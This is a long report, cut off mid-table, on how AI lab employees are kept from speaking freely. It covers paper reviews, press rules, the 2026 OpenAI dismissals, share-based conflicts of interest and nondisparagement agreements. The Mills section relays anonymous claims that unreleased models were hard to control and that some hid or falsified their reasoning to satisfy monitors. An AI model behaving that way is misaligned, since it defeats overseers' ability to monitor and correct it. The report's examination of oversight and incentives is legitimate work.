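Under his agreement with Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith needs the company's sign-off for public writing about his own job, such as his work on Claude's character. He can write freely on any other subject, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he is speaking only for himself and without the approval of Anthropic's communications staff. He also planned to update those staff informally about his writing on AI.

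These terms let Carlsmith tell the public that AI may destroy humanity's future. But he would need Anthropic's permission to publish if he thought it was getting Claude's character badly wrong, a subject he would know far more about than any outsider. Carlsmith felt fairly good about the arrangement but expected some pressures to remain. Social pressure can distort what lab employees say, and the public scrutinises their views on AI differently, which can discourage them from writing at all. He said that being unable to do roughly the writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. However, he was already an established essayist when he negotiated, and a less prominent recruit may get worse terms or never think to ask.

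### Papers

Researchers at a lab usually can't submit a paper for publication until colleagues have checked it for errors and company secrets and a manager has approved it. The best-known dispute over such a review was at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led a team on the ethics of AI, had written a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the harms of large language models, including their energy use and tendency to reproduce prejudice. Google told her to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names from it.

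Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, said reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it left out relevant research. Members of Gebru's team replied that Google often approved papers with much less than two weeks' notice. Gebru sent a message setting conditions for staying, and Google treated it as a resignation. She says the company fired her.

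A company's reviewers can object to a paper because it is poor, reveals a secret or embarrasses their employer, and even the author may not know which reason was decisive. Even if Dean's criticisms of the paper were entirely accurate, Google may have been quicker to make them because the paper criticized a technology the company was building.

In December 2025, Wired reported, citing four anonymous sources, that OpenAI had grown reluctant to publish research on AI's harm to the economy, and that this had contributed to at least two people leaving its economic research team. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a farewell message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and acting as the company's advocate. OpenAI responded that it had widened the scope of its economic research. Job losses are a very different risk from human extinction, but a lab could become reluctant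 to publish research on either. Researchers who expect a refusal may drop a subject without ever submitting a paper for review.

### Interviews and social media

Staff at large companies tend to need permission from the communications department to give interviews, according to Neel Nanda, who led a Google DeepMind team that studies what happens inside AI models. He said this in an online debate in September 2025, having given a long interview to the 80,000 Hours podcast that July. He was partly guessing, and was not quoting Google's rules.

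According to Nanda, a company lets employees talk to journalists or appear on podcasts if it trusts them not to say something that ends up in a hostile headline. For podcasts, the communications staff often insist on a right to edit the recording before it is released. Hosts have little reason to resist, because they want to interview other people from the same company. An employee who causes trouble anyway stops getting permission. Giving interviews without permission is much more serious than posting something provocative online. Nanda could imagine a company firing someone who repeatedly gave interviews on prominent shows against instructions, but he wasn't confident that it would.

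Employees can still say a good deal within these limits. Nanda said that staff at his company could talk fairly openly about the dangers of AI, and that technical language helped. A remark about "self-exfiltration" makes a duller headline than one about a model escaping from its data centre, but a lay audience learns less from it.

Labs seem to supervise social media posts much more lightly than press interviews. Curi (2026), in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, describes labs' posting policies as largely freewheeling and reports that researchers post to celebrate results, insult rivals and comment on the AI race. So an employee may be free to post an alarming risk estimate to her followers but need approval before explaining it to a newspaper with a far larger and less expert readership.

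### Nanda and Soares on what staff leave out

The debate Nanda took part in began with an essay by two outside critics. They argued that many safety-minded lab employees privately think the race to build superhuman AI is unacceptably dangerous and would prefer a ban. They wrote that these employees should say so publicly, and that outsiders should be deeply sceptical of the motives of anyone who joins a lab without doing so.

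Nanda refused to call publicly for a ban. He thought a ban was politically unachievable, and he didn't think that making AI safe was so hard that every less drastic plan would fail. He also expected that a public call would either go unnoticed or reduce his influence inside the company. He worried less about being fired than about senior people coming to see safety researchers as radical troublemakers and no longer listening to them. He suspected that this had already happened to some extent across the industry, after several waves of departures from OpenAI.

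He wrote that audiences should always assume that someone addressing a large public, especially on behalf of a large company, "will not be fully speaking their mind". He regretted that people who watched his podcast interview might draw wrong conclusions from it. But he considered media work a small part of his contribution compared with his research and his efforts to make Google DeepMind's methods safer, and he thought the drawback was worth accepting.

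Nate Soares replied that this misleads the public. He argued that most people who hear a safety researcher on a podcast hear cheerful optimism about her technical work and conclude that scientists have the danger under control. He said that telling people there is a lot of risk is very different from telling them, as a lab employee, that you would like the government to stop every lab, including your own. He reported that several elected officials had noticed that lab staff rarely say they want the government to do this.

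Soares suggested that a researcher being interviewed about something else could mention in a friendly tone, at the start or end, that the whole situation is mad and that stopping would be better. Nanda thought that the researcher's company would probably then stop letting her give interviews. Soares said that a company that withdrew permission for that reason would be using its safety researchers to make itself look responsible. He said that the researcher should take the matter to senior managers and, if they wouldn't let her say what she believed, consider leaving and telling the public why.

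Nanda saw only ordinary corporate caution. Press officers' job is to protect the company's image, and in a large company they may have little contact with the people who decide how to train or release a model. He could therefore infer little from a strict press office about whether he could persuade those people.

Both men could be right. Nanda may well have more influence because he is careful in public, and listeners may still be misled. His advice to audiences helps only people who have heard it, and even they may discount what they hear too little, as people did in the coin-jar experiment. Podcast listeners who don't know that a press office may have edited the recording will probably discount even less.

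The exchange is unusually direct evidence of self-censorship, because Nanda, a current employee, described his own. It isn't evidence that he secretly wants a ban. He reminded readers that a silent employee may simply disagree with the critics. Another participant, who worked on making OpenAI's models more capable, clearly did disagree, writing that AI had only a tiny chance of killing or disempowering humanity within the next few decades.

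A former employee of OpenAI and DeepMind, who had come to share Soares's view, described "a vague miasma of fear" about speaking publicly at OpenAI, and a milder version at DeepMind. In hindsight, there was often nothing specific to fear. For a time the employee hardly cared about keeping the OpenAI job, but still feared angering people enough to be fired. If that experience is common, lab staff may hold back even when they have little to lose and nobody has threatened them. A written promise not to retaliate would help them only if they felt able to rely on it.

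An Anthropic employee whose work includes making models more capable wrote publicly, with about 70% confidence, that a worldwide moratorium on AI progress lasting a few decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee said that expressing such views inside Anthropic had not caused much social trouble, but didn't expect the same at other labs and thought lab staff in general were less blunt than they should be. Leo Gao of OpenAI also spoke out against the AI race, and a commenter who opposed a pause defended his right to do so.

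Everyone in the debate chose to argue publicly about whether lab staff speak openly enough. Employees too nervous to write anything would not appear in it, so the debate probably makes lab staff look freer to speak than they are.

### Dismissals with two explanations

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that a few weeks earlier she had objected to a risky product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The Wall Street Journal, the source for this account, identified the product as an "adult mode". OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her objections were not a factor. She denies the accusation.

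Sayidali and colleagues, who want stronger legal protection for whistleblowers, see the case as part of a pattern. The timing is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, because objecting to risky launches is part of a safety executive's job, and one dismissed for any reason will probably have objected to something recently. But a company that wanted to punish her for objecting would have reason to cite another ground. The public facts fit both retaliation and an unrelated dismissal, and Sayidali and colleagues are right that a dismissed employee can rarely prove retaliation. Her former colleagues can't tell what happened either, and some may decide to be careful in case it was retaliation.

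OpenAI's dismissal of three more safety staff that autumn drew far more attention. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident.

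The three employees whose dismissal OpenAI announced on 1 October had been posting about AI risk for weeks. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) quotes a post of 10 September in which Balesni named his employer and said that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

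OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. After the three published a letter, OpenAI added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

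The three give different accounts. Korbak said that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. He said the reason, given only verbally, was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni had been working on a commitment between companies to keep models monitorable, so that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch misconduct. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) quotes him as saying he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, too, campaigns for whistleblowers, but the quotation is Balesni's own account.

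Wang's case concerned her access to an executive's email. She says OpenAI gave her access for recruiting, and that she asked to have it removed when she no longer needed it, but the IT department didn't remove it. She says she then accidentally opened a sensitive message and told the executive within minutes.

In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny leaking to a news site that had reported on worries about monitoring OpenAI's latest model. They say that Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing documents and kept his managers informed. They concede that OpenAI was still writing its rules on working with outsiders while the Hugging Face investigation was under way. So it's possible that Korbak followed the rules as he understood them and that OpenAI sincerely believed he had broken them.

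The public posts alone probably didn't cause the dismissals, since other lab employees had made similar statements that month and OpenAI announced only three departures. Korbak and Balesni say the reasons they heard concerned what they had told outside safety groups in the course of their work. If their account is right, an OpenAI employee could safely say in public that AI might kill everyone, but risked her job by being too open with an evaluator about a particular model or incident, even though evaluators need that information to do their work.

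The letter argues that the dismissals frightened the remaining staff, because conduct that had been normal a month earlier now seemed to be a firing offence and nobody knew what was still allowed. An unclear rule can silence people more than a strict one, since cautious employees will also avoid saying things that may be permitted. Carlsmith, by contrast, knows which of his essays need approval. The three asked OpenAI to set out in writing how staff may work with outside safety organisations.

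Korbak and colleagues had just lost their jobs and had a strong reason to describe the effect as severe. But they also wrote that, until the week they were fired, OpenAI's staff could raise safety concerns and disagree openly. People who only wanted to damage the company would have been unlikely to volunteer that, although it does make the dismissals look like a sharper break with the past.

In the 2025 debate, Nanda had predicted that labs would avoid firing people for speaking out because it risked creating martyrs. OpenAI gave a reason other than speaking out for these dismissals, but they still made headlines around the world. The publicity may make labs more reluctant to dismiss a known critic, but it gives little protection to an employee unknown to journalists.

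### Open letters and anonymous warnings

Signing the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" was easy for staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, which both endorsed it, but a little harder at Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, opposed the letter in a post, arguing that preaching AI doom and centralising regulation was the greater danger, according to Huxiu's *AI行业超千人联名请愿，请求美国政府建立AI发展速度调控机制* (2026).

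Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientist of Meta's AI division, signed too. He may have signed before Zuckerberg's post appeared, but his name was still there when the list on akrolsmir had grown to 1,171. He added a comment predicting "unprecedented social and safety risks" from AI that could soon surpass the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Meta's director of alignment and risk also signed. Meta would struggle to replace people this senior, so their example may not reassure a junior engineer there.

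Curi's reporting suggests that the best-known researchers can speak freely because they are scarce. Competition between labs had pushed pay for a few of them into the hundreds of millions of dollars, and an OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and accept regulation to keep such people. Some researchers openly criticised a pro-AI political group, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, later dropped a plan to give it another $25 million. Staff said they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company replied that it welcomes internal debate but ultimately bases its policy on what it sees in its own technology.

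When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly criticized its safety practices, several current employees endorsed his concerns. This is stronger evidence than the July letter that staff can speak freely, because they sided with a critic of the company and did not have its management's endorsement.

Other employees would speak only anonymously. In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported the concerns of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, that these had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or gave a false version of it to satisfy the people monitoring them. Many employees no longer believed the companies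 could release such models safely, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

OpenAI told Mills it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic answered that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company had delayed part of a recent model's training to allow more security work.

These anonymous warnings were hardly more alarming than what lab staff had said openly, so they show little sign of self-censorship about AI in general. Anthropic's alignment lead had written under his own name that development was quickly becoming too fast for the company to keep safe, and Balesni's estimate of the chance of extinction was as grim as anything Mills's sources said. The anonymous statements went further mainly by giving details about particular models. Those details were secret, so an employee would have needed anonymity to reveal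 them even at a company that welcomed criticism.

Researchers who spoke to Mills also said they feared that executives would choose profits over safety, and several employees he spoke to thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. An employee could express either opinion without revealing a secret, so confidentiality doesn't explain why these people withheld their names. They more likely feared the consequences, though someone who tells a reporter both secrets and opinions in one conversation will want anonymity for all of it.

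## Company shares and the cost of warning

Some of the consequences lab employees fear are financial. A warning could lower the price of the speaker's shares. It could also lead to her dismissal, and she would then lose her unvested shares, just as Jacob Coxon lost a grant by resigning from Anthropic. In the worst case, the company could cancel shares that had already vested. OpenAI threatened to do this to departing staff who wouldn't sign a promise not to criticise it, but Daniel Kokotajlo still refused to sign. Shares can also influence a researcher who expects no loss, because owning part of a company gives her a reason to believe that it deserves to succeed.

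### What a warning costs the person who gives it

Suppose a researcher has $5 million in vested shares and is deciding whether to say publicly that AI development should stop.

| What happens | Calculation | Cost to her |
|---|---|---|
| Her warning cuts the company's value by 0.1% | 0.1% of $5 million | $5,000 |
| A halt to AI development halves the company's value | 50% of $5 million | $2.5 million |
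| Her warning makes that halt 0.01 percentage points more likely | 0.01% of $2.5 million | $250 |
| The company claws back her vested shares | All of them | $5 million |

A halt would cost her a lot of money, but what one researcher says hardly affects whether it happens. The $5,000 is small for someone with $5 million. Even if she cared only about money, she would have little reason to keep quiet unless speaking could cost her the shares themselves.

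Unvested shares pose a milder version of that threat. If she has another $2 million that hasn't vested, and the warning makes her dismissal one percentage point more likely, her expected loss is $20,000. If the company is certain to fire her, she loses all $2 million. The potential loss also grows with the company's value. Anthropic's value more than quadrupled between its staff share sale early in 2026 and its listing in November, so an employee with an older grant has far more to lose by leaving than she did when she joined.

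Nobody knows how much one employee's warning moves a lab's value, so the 0.1% is only a guess. It is small compared with ordinary price movements. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), Anthropic's shares fell 8.5% on their second day of trading, which would have taken $425,000 off a $5 million holding. Lab employees had by then spent months publicly warning that AI might kill everyone, yet Anthropic had sold its shares for $83, above the $70 to $78 it first advertised. The warnings may have held the price down a little, but they hadn't frightened investors away. An employee who revealed that her company couldn't safely release its next model might lower the price more, because she would be telling investors something new about its future sales.

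The sums are larger for Anthropic's founders. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, Cameron (2026) puts the fortune of each of the seven at more than $20 billion. For someone with $20 billion in shares, a 0.1% fall costs $20 million, and making a halt 0.01 percentage points more likely costs an expected $1 million. A founder's words would probably also affect the share price and the politics more than a researcher's would. Many ordinary employees also hold more than the researcher in the example. Cameron cites an estimate that up to 2,800 employees, about half of Anthropic's staff, have over $10 million.

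The researcher also bears only a tiny fraction of the loss her warning causes. If it takes 0.1% off the value of a $1.5 trillion company, shareholders lose $1.5 billion in total. A colleague with the average holding that EconoTimes calculated for Anthropic loses about $44,000. Her colleagues might resent that even if no manager mentions it, and she might care more about their resentment than about her own $5,000 loss.

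Motivated belief doesn't depend on any of these calculations. A researcher who knows her words won't move the share price may still want the company to be worth what investors pay for it, which gives her a reason to look for flaws in the argument that its models are too dangerous to sell. It is unclear how much the shares add to this bias, because agents paid a flat fee in Moore and colleagues' experiment were biased too.

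### Current valuations and the freedom to sell

Anthropic set its share price on 18 November 2026, and trading began the next day, according to Anthropic (2026). The price of $83 valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The value was about $1.1 trillion counting only the 13.4 billion shares that MarketWatch lists as issued. By 23 November the share price was $87.64.

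OpenAI is still private, so its value is whatever investors agree to in each deal. Staff sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion in October 2025, according to 金融界, compared with $852 billion in the summer 2026 buyback. In November investors put in another $11 billion at a reported valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). In September OpenAI had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it lowered both targets when investors showed less interest than it expected. It now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

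A private company can hurt a former employee who criticizes it by leaving her out of its share sales, even if it lets her keep her shares. Once Anthropic's lock-ups end, its current and former staff will be able to sell on the stock exchange, so they won't depend on company-run sales. But they can also now check the value of their shares at any time during the working day, which may keep the money on their minds more than occasional private valuations did.

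### Should safety staff refuse shares?

In his essay about joining Anthropic, Carlsmith recognised that a salary or shares might make him less inclined to push for things that would hurt the company commercially. He planned to arrange his life so that he would be comfortable leaving or seeing the shares lose value. He already owned shares in listed companies whose fortunes depend on AI.

One commenter asked why he was willing to take equity at all. The commenter thought that anyone shaping Claude's behaviour should first make sure they wouldn't lose huge sums by concluding that further training or release was unsafe. Ideally they would also sell their shares in other AI companies, but the commenter thought these mattered less because lab staff have much more influence over their own company's value.

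Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Employees who influence how a lab trades off safety against commercial success lose money when they choose safety, and they could lose a great deal over a decision as large as dropping out of the AI race. Their shares might bias their judgement about what was best for the world, or lead them to knowingly put their own interests first. He thought the problem was most serious for a lab's leaders, who have the most shares and the most power.

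He decided to accept the shares anyway, at least for now. He wrote that the sum was too large to turn down casually, because he could give it away or use it to gain security, change careers, fund his own projects or help his family. He might give the shares up later, for example if his role became more influential.

Carlsmith's account is easier to believe because he is open about his selfish reasons. But his plan relies on him to notice when the shares have become a problem, which is hard when they may be affecting his own judgment.

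An Anthropic employee who holds equity defended doing so on different grounds. They had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't recall ever thinking about their shares while doing so. They thought social and professional surroundings distort judgement vastly more than equity does. They suggested that even choosing to live in Berkeley or San Francisco easily has ten times the effect.

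Another commenter replied that not thinking about money is poor evidence that money has no influence. The objection is fair, as the doctors at the drug companies' seminars showed. The employee conceded that outsiders had good reason to doubt their word, but still felt sure that the shares mattered very little compared with having a secure, high-status job, being an insider, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong.

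The employee may well be right about which influence is stronger, but the two are hard to separate. Someone at Anthropic works with people whose wealth is tied to the company. If the shares make her colleagues more hopeful about Anthropic, and they in turn make her more hopeful, she would attribute the change to her surroundings. A weaker bias may also be worth removing if it is easier to remove. Another participant concluded that lab staff should refuse the equity and also have an explicit plan for resisting the views of the people around them.

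The participants also discussed whose warnings people would believe. A shareholder who calls for caution is arguing against her own financial interest, which ought to make her more convincing. One participant expected her to be more convincing inside a company, where a shareholder can tell colleagues that slowing down will cost her money too. The public may not be convinced, because many people believe that labs talk about extinction to attract business, and they hear a shareholder's warning as advertising.

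### Shares promised to charity

Canelakes reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in a programme for donating their shares. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. According to an Anthropic employee, the match covers up to half of an early employee's equity and up to a quarter of a later employee's.

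Pledging shares to charity may not remove the conflict of interest if the company matches the pledge. Suppose the researcher with $5 million joined early and pledges half. She keeps $2.5 million in shares, and her chosen charities stand to receive $10 million in shares, three-quarters of it from the company. If her warning lowers the share price by 0.1%, she loses $2,500 and the charities lose $10,000. If she cares as much about the charities' money as her own, the pledge has raised the cost of the warning from $5,000 to $12,500.

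She may also care about money that other people have pledged. Besides the staff pledges and the match, Anthropic has put 846.8 million of its own shares into a charitable fund. Its board may add another 2% of the company for every 50% the company's value rises above a set level. Canelakes, updating an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, puts the three together at about $144 billion at a share price of $87.64. If a warning cut that total by 0.1%, good causes would lose $144 million.

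If she weighs the consequences, a researcher who wants to do as much good as possible and would donate the money from her shares may have a much stronger reason to stay quiet than a selfish colleague with the same shares. She would probably still speak up if she thought it would make human extinction even slightly less likely. But if her complaint were that the company had tested one model carelessly, she might persuade herself that donating the money would do more good than speaking up.

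The employee who defended holding equity had pledged half of theirs to charity, and said that the pledge was still a source of bias. They argued that their own shares barely added to this bias, because colleagues who wanted to fund the same causes held far more. If that is right, an employee who gives up their shares loses the selfish motive but keeps almost all of the charitable one.

The charitable motive can also affect people who have never worked at a lab. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that nonprofits are preparing to expand, although many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. A safety organisation that hopes for some of this money has a reason to want Anthropic's share price to stay high, and perhaps to avoid offending the donors. METR's refusal to take donations from frontier-lab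 employees guards against this.

Anthropic's founders have also promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company's filing describes those promises as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. Because the founders can change their minds, they still have a personal stake in every share.

### A spouse's shares, and shares sold

Some people have a large stake in a lab without owning any of it. Holden Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, left Open Philanthropy in 2024 to write about AI risk at a think tank. Adam Scholl replied to his announcement, *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (Karnofsky, 2024), guessing that Karnofsky might be among the ten people who would personally lose the most money if the world paused AI development. Scholl asked whether he was doing anything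 about this, such as selling the shares.

Karnofsky answered that his wife had no plans to sell her whole stake. The decision was hers, and the shares carried votes that affected how Anthropic was run. He also thought a sale would make little difference, since he couldn't claim to be impartial about a company when he was married to its president. He said he would pause AI development if it were up to him, and that almost everything he advocated would, if anything, reduce the value of the shares.

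He was right that selling wouldn't make him impartial, but it would have removed a financial interest that few people in the world could match. His support for a pause is some evidence that even an enormous stake doesn't stop people from calling for measures that would hurt the whole industry. It is weaker evidence about how freely he could criticise Anthropic itself, where his marriage matters at least as much as the money.

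Beth Barnes, METR's founder, wrote in a 2024 comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that she had sold all her OpenAI equity the year before, to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work. Leaving OpenAI hadn't been enough to end the conflict, because she still held the equity. In September 2021 she had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80% of it, but OpenAI didn't allow her to donate it, put it in a charitable fund or give it to another employee, and she could sell only occasionally. More than a year after the pledge, she therefore still held shares she had promised to give away.

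Barnes's comment also lends some support to the claim that shares aren't the main problem. She thought the biggest forces discouraging researchers from criticising labs over safety were confidentiality agreements, the labs' informal power over critics and their colleagues, and researchers' wish to be neutral experts. She didn't list shares, though she had sold hers by then.

### Cash pay, divestment and binding pledges

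Labs could pay safety staff in cash rather than shares. A lab has to estimate what a share grant is worth when it makes a job offer, so it could pay that amount in cash. The researcher would lose nothing if the share price fell. She would also have no deferred pay to forfeit on leaving, unless the lab held back part of the cash. She would still depend on the company for her salary, and Carlsmith noted that fear of losing a salary can also bias people.

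Carlsmith distinguished replacing safety staff's shares with cash from paying them less. If safety researchers gave up their shares and got nothing in return, those who cared about both safety and money would have a reason to take jobs making models more capable. Equal pay in cash avoids most of that problem, but it would have been a poor substitute for anyone who joined Anthropic early, because the company's shares have since risen so much.

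Employees can decide for themselves to divest, meaning to sell the shares they have. Divestment has the same drawback, since a researcher who sold OpenAI shares in October 2025 missed the company's later rise to two and a half times its value at the time. She must also keep selling as new shares vest, and the unvested ones still give her a reason to avoid dismissal. At a listed company, she also has to contend with the law against insiders trading on important information that isn't public, because a safety researcher may know a good deal about dangerous models that investors don't. She would do better to commit to a schedule of sales in advance than to sell when something at work alarms her.

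A binding pledge to charity ends the employee's personal claim on the shares, but the charity still gains from a higher price until the shares are sold. The pledge therefore works best when the charity receives the shares soon and sells them at once. Lock-ups currently prevent this for most Anthropic staff. Donation matching also discourages a quick sale, because a researcher who sells her shares and donates the cash loses the company's contribution, which for an early employee is worth three times her own.

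Neither cash pay for new hires nor a pledge would protect a researcher from losing shares that have already vested. A lab could remove that threat cheaply by promising in writing never to cancel vested shares or block their sale because of what the owner says. Cash pay costs more and makes most sense for the few people who judge whether a model is safe enough to train further or release. According to one comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, several policy and safety jobs outside the labs already require people to give up or donate their lab equity. Lab employees who make the same kind of judgement see more of the evidence, so it would be odd to demand less of them.

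## Agreements not to criticise a former employer

Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take away departing employees' vested shares unless they promised never to criticise the company. Anthropic also got similar promises from some departing staff, but it never threatened their shares. Both companies dropped the promise from their standard paperwork in 2024.

Unlike a confidentiality agreement, a nondisparagement agreement forbids criticism even when the facts are public, but it doesn't forbid revealing a flattering secret. Suppose an engineer leaves a lab whose unreleased model did very well in a safety test that nobody outside the lab knows about. A nondisparagement agreement would let her praise the result, while a confidentiality agreement would stop her from mentioning it.

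In a forum discussion started by simeon_c, one researcher wrote that he had signed at least three confidentiality agreements with OpenAI, one just to give a talk at its office. He thought these agreements were entirely reasonable, but he objected much more to nondisparagement agreements. He thought anyone who had signed a secret nondisparagement agreement should probably not hold a job where people might take their silence about a company as approval.

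### What OpenAI asked leavers to sign

In mid-May 2024, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike resigned within days of each other. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and other former staff were saying almost nothing. On 17 May, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported a reason for this silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* (2024). OpenAI's departure agreement forbade former employees to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to admit that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign it, or who signed and then broke it, could lose all their vested equity.

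Five days later Vox, the news site that employed Piper, published the papers themselves. In a letter confirming an employee's resignation, OpenAI (2024) told her that she had to sign a "release of claims" within 60 days to keep her vested units, the form that OpenAI equity then took. A release of claims normally means that a person gives up the right to sue over things that have already happened. The release that OpenAI supplied did include this, and it covered claims about retaliation and whistleblowing. But the employee also had to promise:

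- to make no "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" about OpenAI, its officers or its shareholders in a way "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation";
- to keep the terms secret "now and forever" from everyone except her lawyer, tax adviser, accountant and immediate family;
- to pay for any damage that a breach caused, cover OpenAI's legal costs and hand back the equity.

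In return she got to keep the equity she had already earned, and nothing else.

The agreement made no exception for true statements, and a disparaging remark, unlike a libel, can be true. It did let her give information to government agencies and use her rights under labour law, so she could have reported a danger to a regulator but not to a newspaper. Whistleblowers later complained about OpenAI's agreements to the US securities regulator.

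In practice the employee had less than 60 days, because the release lapsed unless she signed it within seven. Vox found this deadline in two cases. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative repeated the seven-day deadline. The other asked for two more weeks and was told that not signing "could impact your equity". Neither had much time to find a lawyer who understood OpenAI's unusual form of equity.

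Most people gave in, according to Vox. One person refused and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then sent him new papers that replaced the threat to cancel his equity with a threat to exclude him from all future share sales. He might then have kept his units for years without being able to sell them. The founding documents of the company that held staff equity gave OpenAI complete discretion over who could sell. They also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested holdings to zero.

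An OpenAI representative told a departing employee that the company was "just doing things by the book". Employment lawyer Chambord Benton-Hayes told Vox that a threat to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

### Altman's apology and the release letters

Sam Altman apologised the day after Piper's first report. He wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. He said the provision should never have been in any company document and that he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

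Vox then checked the signatures and found that Kwon had signed the letter that set the 60-day condition, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, had signed the release. In April 2023, Altman had signed the founding documents that contained the powers to cancel equity and block sales. OpenAI didn't answer when Vox asked whether this contradicted what Altman had said.

A chief executive can sign a long legal document without reading every clause, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that he knew what it said. But Todor Markov, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, accused him of having "directly lied to employees" about his knowledge of OpenAI's practices and his involvement in them. Markov made the accusation in a court declaration in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI (Fortune, 2025). Altman's knowledge matters for judging him, but it didn't change the choice facing a departing employee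 with seven days to sign.

On 22 May OpenAI went further than Altman's apology and said it would remove nondisparagement clauses from its standard departure papers. It also said it would release former employees from their promises not to criticise the company, unless the company had made the same promise to them. Jacob Hilton, a former employee who had signed the standard version, guessed in a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* that this exception covered only the people who had left to found Anthropic and perhaps a few others who had held senior posts.

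The release letters varied. OpenAI told some former staff that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which states an intention but is not quite a release. A person who had worked there in 2017 received a letter that cancelled the ban on criticism but kept the secrecy clause. He wanted to tell people he was free to speak, but the clause still prevented him from admitting there had ever been a ban. He asked OpenAI for permission to disclose it, and OpenAI agreed.

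Beth Barnes of METR pointed out that OpenAI had released her by email, although the original agreement could be changed only by a document signed by both sides. The release may therefore not be binding, but this probably matters little in practice, since OpenAI would have to explain the email if it sued her now.

Piper wrote in the same discussion that about half a dozen former employees she had spoken to before the release had all since told her they were free. Some people who had left before 2019 received no letter, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they asked. OpenAI hadn't yet promised to let its critics join share sales. It said only that former employees had always been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that it didn't expect this to change.

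### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked on AI governance at OpenAI from 2022 until 2024, when he resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AI that is generally smarter than people. He refused to sign the departure agreement, which put about $2 million of equity at risk, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. In the discussion that simeon_c started, Kokotajlo said the equity would probably have made up at least 85% of his family's net worth.

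He was prepared to give up $2 million because he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he wanted to say, was a little afraid of media attention and didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined, so he could comment only on things that the public already knew or could find out without him.

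OpenAI's later promise covered people who hadn't signed the agreement, so Kokotajlo kept his equity if the company honoured it. He had no way of knowing this when he refused to sign.

His case supports two conclusions. The threat of losing most of a family's wealth didn't silence everyone. But few people would accept that loss to keep the right to say something they hadn't yet thought of. Someone leaving with no particular complaint had little reason to refuse to sign, though she might sign in good faith and then see the company do something alarming six months later.

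### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one employee a significant sum to promise never to criticise it and never to mention the promise. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that the company had never tied such agreements to vested equity. He said it had until recently included standard nondisparagement terms in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. Anthropic had started removing these terms on 1 June, ten days after the second Vox report, because, he said, it had recognised that they conflicted with its mission.

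Neel Nanda confirmed in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that when he left Anthropic in mid-2022, after six months there, he signed an agreement not to criticise the company. He published the main clauses, so readers can compare them with OpenAI's.

| | OpenAI's standard release, 2024 | Nanda's agreement with Anthropic, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
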